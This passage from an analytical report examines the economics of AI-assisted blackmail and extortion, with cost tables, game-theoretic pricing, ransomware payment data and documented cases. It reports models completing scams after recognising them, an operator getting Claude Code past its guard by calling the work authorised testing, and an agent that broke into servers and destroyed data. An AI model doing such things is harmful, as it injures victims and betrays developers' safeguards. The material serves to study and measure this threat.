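If "several thousand dollars" means $3,000, finding the affair cost $20 per mailbox. That price is out of date, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old. Carlini and colleagues had already found that a small model was better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

If a small model can now, in late 2026, do what only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do then, and small models cost no more to run than they did in 2025, reading the archive once would cost roughly $60 to $100, the same as the password search. That is 40 to 67 cents per employee. Many emails are in more than one employee's mailbox, so $1 per mailbox is a safer figure. The cost could be lower for someone with their own hardware. By November 2026, Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, on a laptop.

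The cost of the audio search can be updated more directly, because Carlini and colleagues reported its size. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word, and the 680 files came to about 3.6 million tokens. *Tailored Truths* (2025), an experiment on persuasion, used a small text model that cost about 20 cents per million tokens in January 2025. At that rate the audio search would cost about 70 cents instead of $15, though developers often charge more for audio than for text.

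People are more expensive, even when they are forced to work. *Tailored Truths* cites a report by the news outlet Frontier Myanmar that trafficking victims in the country's scam compounds receive the equivalent of $2.13 an hour. An average Enron mailbox holds about 3,300 emails, which would take a person just over nine hours to read at ten seconds each.

The table compares these costs, again assuming that an attempt brings in $10 on average (a 2% chance of a $500 payment). The reading speed, the $20 wage and the revenue are illustrative, and reading is the only cost included.

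| Who reads the mailbox | Cost of reading | Average result per mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| A person paid $20 an hour | $185 | $175 loss |
| A trafficked worker at $2.13 an hour | $20 | $10 loss |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025 | $20 | $10 loss |
| A small model in late 2026 | $1 | $9 gain |

So the best model of 2024 cost about as much as forced labour, and neither would have made the search profitable. A small model probably makes it profitable now. The profit would be smaller for a large modern mailbox, because reading 30,000 emails instead of 3,300 would cost about $9.

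### Putting names to anonymous accounts

People reveal secrets such as affairs, debts and illnesses on public forums under false names. A blackmailer can use such a post without breaking into anything, but must first find out who wrote it. This used to take a skilled investigator hours.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the people behind online accounts. The researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real names on LinkedIn. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from each profile, then had an agent with web search try to identify the person. The agent named 226 users (67%) correctly, named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each profile cost $1 to $4 to process,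 or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

The agents did less well on two smaller sets of Reddit users, with recall of 25% to 52% and precision of 72% to 90%. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

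The researchers then built a system for matching accounts in bulk and set it to answer only when it was confident enough that 99% of its matches would be correct. At that threshold, it linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. In a harder test, linking the same person's accounts in different Reddit film communities, it found 2.8% of the true matches.

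These results probably overstate how many real anonymous accounts an agent could identify. As Lermen and colleagues point out, people who post a link to their real name weren't trying very hard to hide. Somebody who creates an account just to confess to an affair is likely to leave fewer clues. If an agent correctly identified 10% of such accounts, each correct name would cost $10 to $40. That would leave no profit if victims paid $10 on average, but it would be a small expense for a victim who would pay $500.

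Precision may also be lower in practice, because the bulk tests mostly assumed that every account had a match among the candidates. When few accounts do, more of the system's answers will be wrong. A blackmailer loses little by threatening the wrong person, but that person still receives a frightening message, which counts as harm under Levy's theory even though there was no secret to find.

### The price of a conversation

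Most of the work in a long scam is conversation. In romance-baiting scams, workers build an online relationship with someone and then push a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), which drew on interviews with 145 insiders from these scams, reports that about 87% of the workforce handles repetitive, scripted text conversations. The paper also reports a blinded trial in which 46% of participants did what an AI agent asked, compared with 18% for human operators.

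*Tailored Truths* gives an idea of the savings. Its most expensive method cost less than half a cent for a 15-minute debate with a person. Fifteen minutes at the Myanmar rate would cost 53 cents, or 119 times as much.

The saving of more than 90% in *Cheap Date?* was for a whole romance scam, of which talking is only one part. That figure needs some care because most attempts failed. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), the study ran 19 models a total of 190 times, and an agent got as far as emailing a request for a bank transfer with payment details in only 21 runs, all with open-weight models. Some models could still be useful to scammers despite the 11% success rate overall, because many of the failures came from very small or well-guarded models.

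Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, studied a much simpler fraud, in which a seller on a site such as Facebook Marketplace offers free furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, tested ten models with four kinds of buyer, from credulous to guarded. In each conversation, the same model played both seller and buyer. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended in payment, usually by the third exchange. Running all 1,200 cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. Four open-weight models cost less than half a cent per payment, and the most expensive model that took any money cost about 13 cents per payment.

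The buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, so the 61% success rate is almost no evidence of how people would behave. The differences between buyers are more informative. Three kinds of buyer paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam, but the guarded buyer, who wanted evidence of a real, findable person, paid in only 21%.

The two studies got different results for the leading closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. In *Cheap Date?*, none of these models got as far as asking for money. In Squire's tests, Grok refused every time and Claude Opus usually agreed to payment on delivery, but a GPT model collected money in 75% of its conversations and Claude Sonnet in 65%. The most likely explanation is that Squire's instructions never called the scheme a scam, and delivery fees are ordinary. But in 133 conversations, the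 sellers recognised the scam and took the money anyway.

A blackmail demand is harder to make look innocent than Squire's scheme was, so closed models would probably refuse it more often. Open-weight models are the greater concern. When the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much models help with fraud, only 5% to 7% of responses looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards.

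*Cheap Date?* and *I Do Intend to Deliver* both study fraud, not blackmail. Their message costs still apply to blackmail, because the cost of producing a message depends on its length, not on whether it is flattering or threatening. Their success rates don't apply, because Squire's buyers wanted furniture, while a blackmail victim wants only the blackmailer's silence.

Real scams still use people as well as models. Kinetz (2026), in *Four days to make victims fall in love*, describes a trafficked worker whose AI software let him chat with more than 100 people at once. As of the end of 2025, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* had found no reports of a romance scam that was automated from start to finish.

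### What still limits blackmail

Reading and conversation no longer cost enough to prevent most blackmail. Access to private data and the chance of payment now matter far more. The profit condition from the start, q × P > c + s, makes this easy to see. (The calculations that follow are illustrations.)

Reading a mailbox adds about $1 to c. Conversation adds almost nothing, because the agent needs to talk only to people whose secrets it has found. Suppose it finds a secret in one mailbox in 20 and then holds a hundred exchanges with the owner, each as long as a debate in *Tailored Truths*. These exchanges cost 45 cents per victim, or about 2 cents per mailbox read. If an attempt still brings in $10 on average, just under $9 remains to cover access to the mailbox, the cost of collecting the money and the expected punishment.

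Further cuts in model prices would hardly change this. The operator would gain another $1 per mailbox if reading became free, compared with $10 if twice as many victims paid.

#### Access to private data

Carlini and colleagues assumed the attacker already had access to the victim's computer, so their cost estimates exclude the break-in. An operator who had to pay $50 for each mailbox would lose money on the average victim, however cheaply a model could read the mail. A single $50,000 attack that steals 100,000 mailboxes would lower that cost to 50 cents each.

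Cheaper searching of stolen data for secrets also makes break-ins more profitable. If finding a flaw in a program costs $1,000 and a crude attack earns 30 cents per user, the program needs more than 3,300 users before the flaw is worth finding. If a tailored blackmail demand earns $9 per user, 112 users are enough. Programs that had too few users to be worth attacking might then become targets.

Models can help find the flaws too. Carlini and colleagues had one examine 200 Chrome extensions. It flagged 54 possible flaws, of which 19 were real, three of them severe. Models have improved a lot since then, so access is unlikely to remain as strong a barrier as it was in 2025. Re-identification avoids that barrier, but only for secrets that people have already posted.

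#### The chance of payment

If P is $500 and reading a mailbox costs $1, an operator who already has the mailboxes breaks even when one owner in 500 pays. Affairs alone might be enough to break even. If one mailbox in 150 reveals an affair, as in the Enron archive, 30% of those owners need to pay. If Carlini is right that nearly everyone has something to hide, the operator could use any kind of secret to threaten almost every owner, and only about one in 500 would need to pay.

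None of these experiments shows whether people would pay that often, because no real victim received a demand. The price could also fall if people got several demands a month, because they might have less money for each one or take them all for spam.

#### Collecting the money

*Cheap Date?* stopped at the request for a transfer, and Squire deliberately left out opening accounts and moving money. These steps may be expensive, since banks can block transfers and money launderers take a share. If they cost the operator 40% of each payment, average takings fall from $10 to $6 per attempt. This $4 loss exceeds the entire cost of reading the mail, but it wouldn't stop an operator with cheap access.

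Fixed collection costs matter more for small demands. A cost of $20 per payment is only 4% of a $500 demand, but it would make a $15 demand unprofitable. Collection costs may therefore protect people with trivial secrets the most.

#### Punishment

Scale weakens punishment by spreading one prison sentence over more attempts. Suppose again that an offender would pay $90,000 to avoid prison. If prison is certain, the sentence works out at $1,800 per attempt for someone who makes 50 attempts by hand, but 9 cents per attempt for an operator whose agents make a million. For s to reach $9, the operator would have to face a punishment they would pay $9 million to avoid.

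Large operators may also run a higher risk of arrest, because each of a million targets could go to the police. If each attempt has an independent one in 10,000 chance of leading to an arrest, the operator has a 63% chance of being arrested within the first 10,000 attempts. At $9 each, those attempts would have earned $90,000, about as much as the sentence would cost the operator. An operator who launches all million attempts in a single day, before anyone can investigate, would earn $9 million and face the same sentence.

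## Whether victims pay, how much, and when threats are believed

A blackmailer gains little from cheap searches if victims refuse to pay. Whether they pay depends on a bargain in which the blackmailer doesn't know what silence is worth to the victim, and the victim doesn't know whether refusing will lead to exposure or whether paying will prevent it. *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* (Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright) describes a similar problem in attacks that both encrypt and steal files. Victims are often unsure whether the criminals have copied anything, and the criminals struggle to estimate what the files are worth.

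### When it makes sense to pay

Daniel Ellsberg analysed the victim's choice in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, using "blackmail" to mean any coercion by threat, including threats between states. He defined the victim's "critical risk" as the highest chance of punishment at which refusing is still worthwhile. If a blackmailer demands $200 and exposure would cost the victim $1,000, the critical risk is 20%, and the victim should pay if the chance of exposure is higher. The threat can therefore work even if the victim thinks the blackmailer is probably bluffing.

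This assumes that paying ends the danger. If it doesn't, A is buying only a lower risk, and the most A should pay is

(r − k) × L

where r is the chance of exposure after a refusal, k is the chance of exposure after payment, and L is the loss that exposure would cause. If r is 60%, k is 20% and L is $1,000, A should pay no more than $400. (The dollar examples here are illustrations until the survey and payment data.) A blackmailer whose threats everyone believes still can't collect if everyone expects him to publish anyway.

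Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why r and k are both hard for the blackmailer to control. A may doubt that B will bother to publish, and once A has paid, B has little reason to keep his promise. Schelling thought that such bargainers need to commit themselves by giving up the freedom to change their minds. In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to free his hostage but fears that the hostage will identify him, and the hostage can't make a promise of silence binding. Schelling suggested that the hostage could confess to something shameful, or do it on the spot, so that the kidnapper would have a secret to reveal if the hostage talked.

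A blackmailer who expects more victims has a different reason to follow through, since doing so makes his later threats more believable. Suppose B plans to threaten 1,000 more people, exposure would cost each of them $500 on average, and publishing A's secret raises their estimate of r by one percentage point. Each should then be willing to pay $5 more, so B can gain up to $5,000 by publishing, even though he gets nothing from A. With a million future victims, the gain could reach $5 million.

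A blackmailer's past conduct can influence future victims only if they hear about it and know that the same blackmailer is now threatening them. Victims who pay usually say nothing, so others rarely learn that a blackmailer kept a promise. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) describes a similar difficulty for ransomware gangs, which do best with a reputation for being tough on people who refuse and fair to people who pay. A victim who complains online may say only that the files are gone, without explaining how the negotiation went.

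Cartwright and colleagues also adapt a model of kidnapping by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, which shows how weak a perfectly calm criminal would be. The criminal makes a demand and the victim makes a counter-offer. The further the offer falls below the demand, the likelier the criminal is to destroy the files in anger. Let a be the chance of this when the victim offers nothing, and W the value of the files to the victim. If the police never catch anyone, the best demand is

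D = W × a / (1 + a)

For files worth $1,000, the criminal's best demand is $200 when a, the chance that he destroys them in anger if offered nothing, is 25%, and zero when a is zero. A criminal who never loses his temper would accept a dollar rather than nothing, so a victim who knows this will offer a dollar. The same logic applies when the threat is to publish a secret.

Refusing to haggle also helps the criminal, but only if victims believe the refusal. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, argue that a discount for one victim encourages the rest to hold out. A gang therefore needs a reputation for never lowering its price, and it must have no known last victim. If it did, it would have no reason to look tough with that victim, so the second-to-last could expect a discount too, and so on back to the first. Some real gangs did haggle. When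 an employee of the security company F-Secure told four gangs that their price was too high, they offered discounts ranging from nothing to 67%.

### One price or many

Suppose now that all victims believe the threat, expect payment to end the matter, and can't haggle. Their willingness to pay equals the damage that exposure would do, and it ranges evenly from $0 to $1,000. A blackmailer who can't tell them apart has to charge everyone the same price, p. The share who pay is 1 − p/1,000, so the average take per victim is

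p × (1 − p/1,000)

Suppose the most that each victim would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. If a blackmailer demands the same amount from everyone, the best demand is $500, which half the victims pay, for an average of $250 per victim. At $300, 70% pay, and at $700, 30% pay, so either demand brings in an average of $210. A blackmailer who knows the most each victim would pay can demand just under that amount, so everyone pays and the average is almost $500.

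The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the blackmailer knows only whether a victim is in the upper or lower half. The best price is still $500 for the upper half but falls to $250 for the lower half. The figures are for 1,000 victims and a blackmailer who exposes everyone who refuses.

| Pricing | Victims who pay | Secrets exposed | Blackmailer's income | Victims' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
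| One price | 500 | 500 | $250,000 | $375,000 |
| Two prices | 750 | 250 | $312,500 | $343,750 |
| A price for each victim | 1,000 | 0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Better information always helps the blackmailer. A little of it also helps victims as a group, because some people in the lower half can now afford to avoid exposure, but perfect information hurts them, because everyone pays as much as their secret is worth. An economist who treats hush money as a mere transfer would subtract the blackmailer's income from the victims' loss. This leaves $125,000 of harm with a single price and none with perfect pricing, even though victims lose a third more under perfect pricing.

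Perfect pricing would also prevent the failed bargains that worried Mowshowitz, but it is an upper limit. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) points out that finding and interpreting an organisation's private documents takes effort, and agents have made that work easy. A mailbox may show what someone earns, but it is a poorer guide to whether their spouse would forgive an affair.

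The main published model, in *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences* (2020), finds a similar pattern with less tidy numbers. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright surveyed 149 people at the University of Kent about their computer files. On average, respondents said they would pay £103 to recover the files and would want £719 in compensation for losing them. The paper bases its estimates mainly on the compensation answers, because people tend to understate what they would pay.

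Based on those answers, the most profitable single ransom was about £950. Only about 10% of victims would pay it, but it would bring in £99 per victim, compared with about £60 for a ransom of £150 that over 40% would pay. The higher ransom earns more because a few people value their files very highly. It also does more damage, with an average loss of about £250 per victim, compared with £140 at a ransom of £300.

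Charging a separate price to people who valued their files at less than £500 raised the criminals' revenue by about a third. It also cut the average victim's loss by £30 to £50, much as two prices do in the table. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues thought the extra money for criminals would probably outweigh this benefit. The survey was small and concerned files, not secrets, so the amounts are weak evidence about blackmail. The more useful result is that a low payment rate doesn't show that extortion is failing, since the most profitable price may be one that nearly everyone refuses.

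### Bluffs and fabricated evidence

AI agents make real threats cheap and bluffs even cheaper. Suppose the victims in the pricing example can't tell a real threat from a bluff, and bluffers never expose anyone. If half of all threats are bluffs, victims' willingness to pay halves, the best single price falls to $250, and the average take falls to $125. If nine in ten are bluffs, the average take falls to $25.

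A bluff that costs 2 cents would still be very profitable at that point, so more bluffers would join. Once fewer than one threat in 250 was real, the average threat would bring in less than $1, and an operator who spends $1 reading each mailbox would lose money. Bluffers could keep making a profit until only one threat in 12,500 was real. This resembles Miceli's used-car market, where buyers' doubts about dishonest sellers drive honest sellers away.

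A blackmailer with a real secret can partly avoid this problem by describing the secret to the victim. Someone who receives the details of their own affair knows that the sender has found out about it, but not whether the sender will publish. Companies, however, often don't know what data has left their network.

*Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) examines victims' uncertainty about whether their data was stolen, using records from the Dutch police and a company that helps victims. In about half the cases, it was still unclear afterwards whether the criminals had taken any data. Where the evidence was clearer, 37.5% of victims paid if data had probably left the network, compared with 28.9% if it hadn't. The paper's model predicts that criminals will usually claim to have stolen data, whether they have or not.

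In six reported cases, criminals claimed to have stolen a victim's files. Four of the victims weren't convinced, and none of the four later appeared on the criminals' leak site, though two of them paid anyway because they had no adequate backups. The other two victims saw lists of the stolen files. One recognised customer data and paid to keep it private. The other decided from the list that the files weren't important and refused to pay.

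B can fabricate a picture of anyone drinking whiskey without having to search for real evidence. A will know the picture is fake, but the threat still works if A's followers would believe the picture is real. Suppose they would believe such a picture 90% of the time and their belief would cost A $1,000. If B is otherwise certain to publish, A should pay up to $900 to prevent it. If fakes become so common that followers believe only 30% of such pictures, that maximum falls to $300.

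B's genuine photograph loses value too, since A can call it a fake. Secrets that outsiders can check, such as a bank transfer or a hotel booking, should keep more of their value. Sexual images should too, because they may be humiliating even when everyone knows they are fake.

### How many ransomware victims pay

The best data on payment comes from ransomware and data extortion against organisations. Coveware, which negotiates with criminals on behalf of victims, publishes figures from its own cases. The average yearly payment rate in those cases, as reported by Coveware's owner Veeam, fell from about 77% in 2019 to 24% in 2025. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) puts the rate for the second quarter of 2026 at 19%, the lowest on record, and at 15% for victims threatened only with the publication of stolen data.

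Both rates rose slightly in the third quarter, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), but nearly 80% of incidents still ended without payment. The median payment was $400,000 and the average was $1,025,278. These amounts vary widely from quarter to quarter, and the median had been $150,000 in the previous one.

The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, traced about $820 million in payments to ransomware gangs in 2025 and expected the total to reach about $900 million as it identified more. The share of victims who paid fell to 28%, from 79% in 2022 according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Most of that drop came in 2025, when Coveware's rate fell only from 30% to 24%. Part of the drop in Chainalysis's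 figure may reflect how victims are counted, because gangs claimed 50% more attacks that year and can claim victims they never had.

Two other sources show that findings depend heavily on who is sampled. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports on the negotiations that the security company GuidePoint handled, only 29 of them in the third quarter of 2026. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (Sophos, 2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries. Of the victims whose data criminals had encrypted, 48% paid, and Sophos puts the four-year average at roughly half.

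| Data from | Period | How collected | Share who paid | Size of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | April to June 2026 | Its own cases | 19% (15% where criminals only stole data) | Median $150,000 |
| GuidePoint | July to September 2026 | 29 of its own negotiations | Just under 21% | Average $321,000 |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | Cryptocurrency payments it traced | 28% | Median almost $60,000 |
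| Sophos | Survey in early 2026 | Answers from IT and security leaders | 48% of those with encrypted data | Median $769,000 |

Encryption probably explains some of the gap, since a company that can't operate has a more urgent reason to pay than one that fears embarrassment. Coveware's clients have also hired professional negotiators, who generally advise against paying.

The history of the gang CL0P is more relevant to mass blackmail than any of these averages. CL0P has repeatedly found a flaw in widely used business software, copied data from every customer it could reach, and threatened to publish it. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of more than 100 victims paid in 2021, nearly 20% of 100 to 150 victims in early 2023, and about 2.5% of 2,000 to 3,000 victims a few months later. Coveware recorded no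 payments from the next campaign, in 2024, and very few victims even replied in 2025.

CL0P had ample opportunity to build a reputation, but its payment rate still collapsed. In terms of the formula, Coveware's explanation is that victims got too little for paying. Companies still had to tell regulators about the theft, they could still face lawsuits, and the gang might keep the data. Even at a payment rate of 2.5%, though, 2,000 to 3,000 victims would include 50 to 75 payers, roughly twice as many as in either earlier campaign. A low payment rate protects people only if threatening more of them is expensive. If 2.5% of victims paid $500 each, the average income per mailbox would be $12.50, well above the $1 cost of reading it.

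It's hard to say whether individuals would pay more often than companies. The law rarely requires people to disclose an affair, so silence can be worth more to a person than to a company that has to report a data theft anyway. Individuals are also less likely to have a lawyer telling them to refuse. Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) found in *An investigation of individual willingness to pay ransomware* that people who worried more about a data breach were willing to pay a larger ransom. But individuals also get plenty of spam and may delete a real threat along with it.

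Each refusal to pay also helps other potential victims by making extortion less profitable, which is the main argument for banning payments. A frightened person has little reason to consider that benefit to others.

### Whether payers get what they paid for

A company that pays blackmailers to keep stolen data secret has only their promise, whereas it can test a decryption key immediately. Veeam gives two recent reasons to distrust such promises. When police raided the ransomware gang LockBit in February 2024, they found data that the gang had claimed to delete after victims paid. In June 2026, a gang called Icarus stole customer data from the software company Klue. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second group had samples of it and the victims' names. If AI agents make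 stolen data cheap to search, this problem could become more common, because several blackmailers may read the same stolen mailbox and paying one doesn't silence the others.

Demands for a second payment seem less common than these stories suggest. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) examined 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023, along with 237 negotiation transcripts. Negotiation continued after payment 7.6% of the time, and they found no evidence that repeat extortion was common. Among the victims who paid, 2.5% never received a key and 6.7% received one that was late or didn't fully work.

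These results may be too reassuring when applied to blackmail. Most of the cases involved encrypted files, which the criminal no longer controls once the victim has a working key. A blackmailer who knows a secret can keep using it against the victim for as long as it matters.

Victims were more likely to pay after a high demand followed by a large discount than after a low fixed demand, which is the paradox in the paper's title. Meurs and colleagues attribute this to selection rather than to the high demand itself, because victims who got as far as a discount were already more likely to pay. For example, richer organisations were more likely to negotiate, and organisations with usable backups were much less likely to pay.

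### Why known blackmail is so rare

In a blog post, Katja Grace asks why she sees so little blackmail. Many people have done something embarrassing, evidence of it is often easy to get, and plenty of people have few scruples. If blackmailers carried out their threats, everyone else should regularly see information published to shame a victim. Grace couldn't remember this ever happening.

One of her suggestions is that blackmailers fear the victim's reaction, because the wrong is so blatant that the victim may retaliate, for instance by publicly naming them. This explains well why friends and colleagues don't blackmail each other, but fear of retaliation gives little protection against an anonymous operator on another continent.

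Her other suggestion is that blackmail is common but hidden, because blackmailers usually choose a price that the victim will pay. Berman suspected the same. This is harder to believe if blackmailers carry out their threats, since in the pricing example half the victims refuse the best single price and are exposed. To keep blackmail hidden, blackmailers would have to know each victim well enough to set a price that victim would pay. That is plausible for a former lover, and it may become plausible for an agent that has read ten years of someone's mail.

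Threats could also fail without anyone else finding out. A victim who refuses to pay doesn't want to reveal the secret, and a blackmailer with no other victims gains nothing by publishing it. If the secret comes out, its release may look like an ordinary leak or a public accusation. There may also have been few attempts, because finding a stranger's secret used to cost more than it was worth.

Ransomware gangs are a useful comparison because their threats are public. The Maze gang began publishing the data of victims who refused to pay in November 2019, and other gangs copied it. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026. Unlike someone who blackmails a single acquaintance, gangs have names and a steady supply of new victims, so publishing one victim's data can frighten the next.

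If that difference explains Grace's puzzle, operators who blackmail thousands of people should publicly expose many secrets. If good pricing explains it, agents could make blackmail far more common while hardly anyone noticed. The number of secrets that become public is therefore a poor measure of how common blackmail is. Surveying people about whether they have been threatened should work better.

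## Recorded cases and harms, and which theories they fit

Nobody knows how often criminals use AI agents for extortion. The evidence comes from a few detailed investigations, from complaints that rarely show what software the offender used, and from criminals who have reasons to exaggerate.

### One operator and 17 organisations

In 2025 one person used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage but says in another that some exceeded $500,000. The operator relied on the threat of exposure instead of encrypting the victims'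 files, which makes the case much closer to blackmail than ordinary ransomware is.

The operator gave the agent standing instructions, which covered preferred methods and how to rank targets, and falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Within those instructions, Claude decided how to get into each network, which files to copy and how to word the demand. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to ask for, whereas the Enron experiment had shown only that a model could find secrets.

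Anthropic doesn't report who paid, so readers can't tell whether the prices were well chosen. In spring 2026, 15% of Coveware's clients paid when criminals had only stolen data. At that rate, two or three of the 17 victims would have paid.

Claude also drew up "profit plans" that listed several ways to make money from each victim. Anthropic published a simulated example, in which one option is to blackmail an organisation's biggest donors individually by threatening to reveal their donations. Anthropic doesn't report that the operator tried this. An agent that already had the donor list could do it with little extra work, turning one stolen database into many separate cases of blackmail.

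Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, the criminals posted material stolen from a technology company on a public website to pressure the company to pay. A different actor stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, by extortion or sale.

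In these operations, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so typical misuse is probably less impressive. It also sees only what criminals do with its own models, so its records would not include an operator running an open-weight model.

### Ransomware that nobody could undo

Sysdig, a cloud security company, gave the name JadePuffer to the operator behind what it considers the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent broke into one server, attacked a second that held a working database, and encrypted 1,342 configuration records. It then deleted the originals along with whole databases, and left a ransom note. The agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code during the attack. When a login failed, it issued a correct fix 31 seconds later. Clark takes this speed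 and the running commentary in the code as signs that no person was at the keyboard.

Clark told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers beforehand (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, 2026). The agent logged in to the database with credentials it hadn't found on the victim's systems, which suggests that someone had obtained them in an earlier break-in.

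The attack was badly flawed as a way of making money. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't recover the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation, and the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a live wallet, and Clark couldn't tell whether the operator controlled it. According to a comment in its code, the agent had backed up the data before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of this.

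Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thought these mistakes looked like an amateur's (quoted in Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). He also objected to coverage that credited the attack to the model and left out the person directing it.

JadePuffer's attack was extortion but not blackmail, since the note threatened the loss of data, not the exposure of a secret. The case is still relevant to what happens when attacks become cheap. A ransomware gang that depends on its reputation has to be able to return the files, but an operator who spends next to nothing on an attack may not bother to check that they can be recovered, and the victim loses the data whether or not anyone profits. Here, paying did not change the chance of losing the files, so under the earlier formula for when to pay, a well-informed victim should have paid nothing.

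### What TITAN claims and what is known

TITAN, a ransomware group that appeared in April 2026, advertises an AI tool for reading stolen files. The group claims that the tool sorts documents by sensitivity, finds undeclared revenue and false invoices, and picks out the files whose exposure would do the most damage (Cyber Security News, *Ransomware Gang Claims AI Can Analyze 700GB of Stolen Data Every Hour*, 2026). An article in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta adds the claim that the tool calculates the largest ransom a victim can certainly pay (Самусенко, *ИИ-вымогатели*, 2026).

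No independent test has confirmed any of this. TITAN does have a leak site, which had listed 24 victims in 10 countries by late August, including ten victims in Italy. The listings are also partly advertisements. SOCRadar (2026), which tracks such sites, recorded one whose title describes the files as "analyzed using TITAN AI". The group has reason to impress both the victims it wants to pay and the criminals it recruits, who carry out the attacks and keep 90% of the ransom.

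The claim about speed is at least plausible in terms of cost. If, for illustration, 1% of the 700 gigabytes were text worth reading, that would be about 1.75 billion tokens, which would cost $350 to process at the price of the small model in *Tailored Truths*. The claim about ransoms is harder to believe, because a company's accounts don't show what it would pay to keep a particular file private.

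Other criminals are interested in tools like this. The Russian article also describes leaked chats in which members of another gang, The Gentlemen, discussed using their own models to search stolen data for valuable files. Arete (2026), a company that responds to such attacks, found that in the first quarter of the year criminals were using AI to analyse stolen data faster. According to Breached.Company (2026), AI appeals to gangs because people used to have to search terabytes of files for the few documents that would alarm a company's lawyers, and gangs often demanded sums that had little to do with what they had taken.

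Finding those documents matters more when exposure is the only threat. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* (2026) reports that 78% of extortion cases involved encryption in 2025, down from around 90% or more in earlier years.

Of these cases, TITAN's claim to detect tax evasion comes closest to blackmail as private law enforcement. An Italian-language listing on its site accuses a company of systematic tax evasion. The group also advertises ready-made reports for tax agencies, data-protection authorities and the media. The ransomware gang ALPHV carried out a threat of this kind in November 2023, when it complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that a company it had attacked had failed to disclose the breach.

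### Sextortion

Far more is known about the blackmail of individuals when the secret is a sexual image. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 75,000 sextortion submissions to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. The table shows only those from people who gave their age. The averages are total losses divided by the number of complaints, so they include people who paid nothing.

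| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20 to 29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30 to 39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40 to 49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50 to 59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

Just over half of these people were under 30, which fits poorly with Hanson's expectation that blackmail would affect elites most, although rich victims may prefer hiring a lawyer to reporting to the FBI. Average losses rise with age, and people over 60 lost about 21 times as much as people under 20. This may reflect price discrimination, but it would also happen if offenders asked every victim for as much as that victim could send.

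Reports of financially motivated sextortion of children have grown quickly. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, or NCMEC (2026), received more than 50,000 in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. Most came from online companies. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the worst year yet for teenagers.

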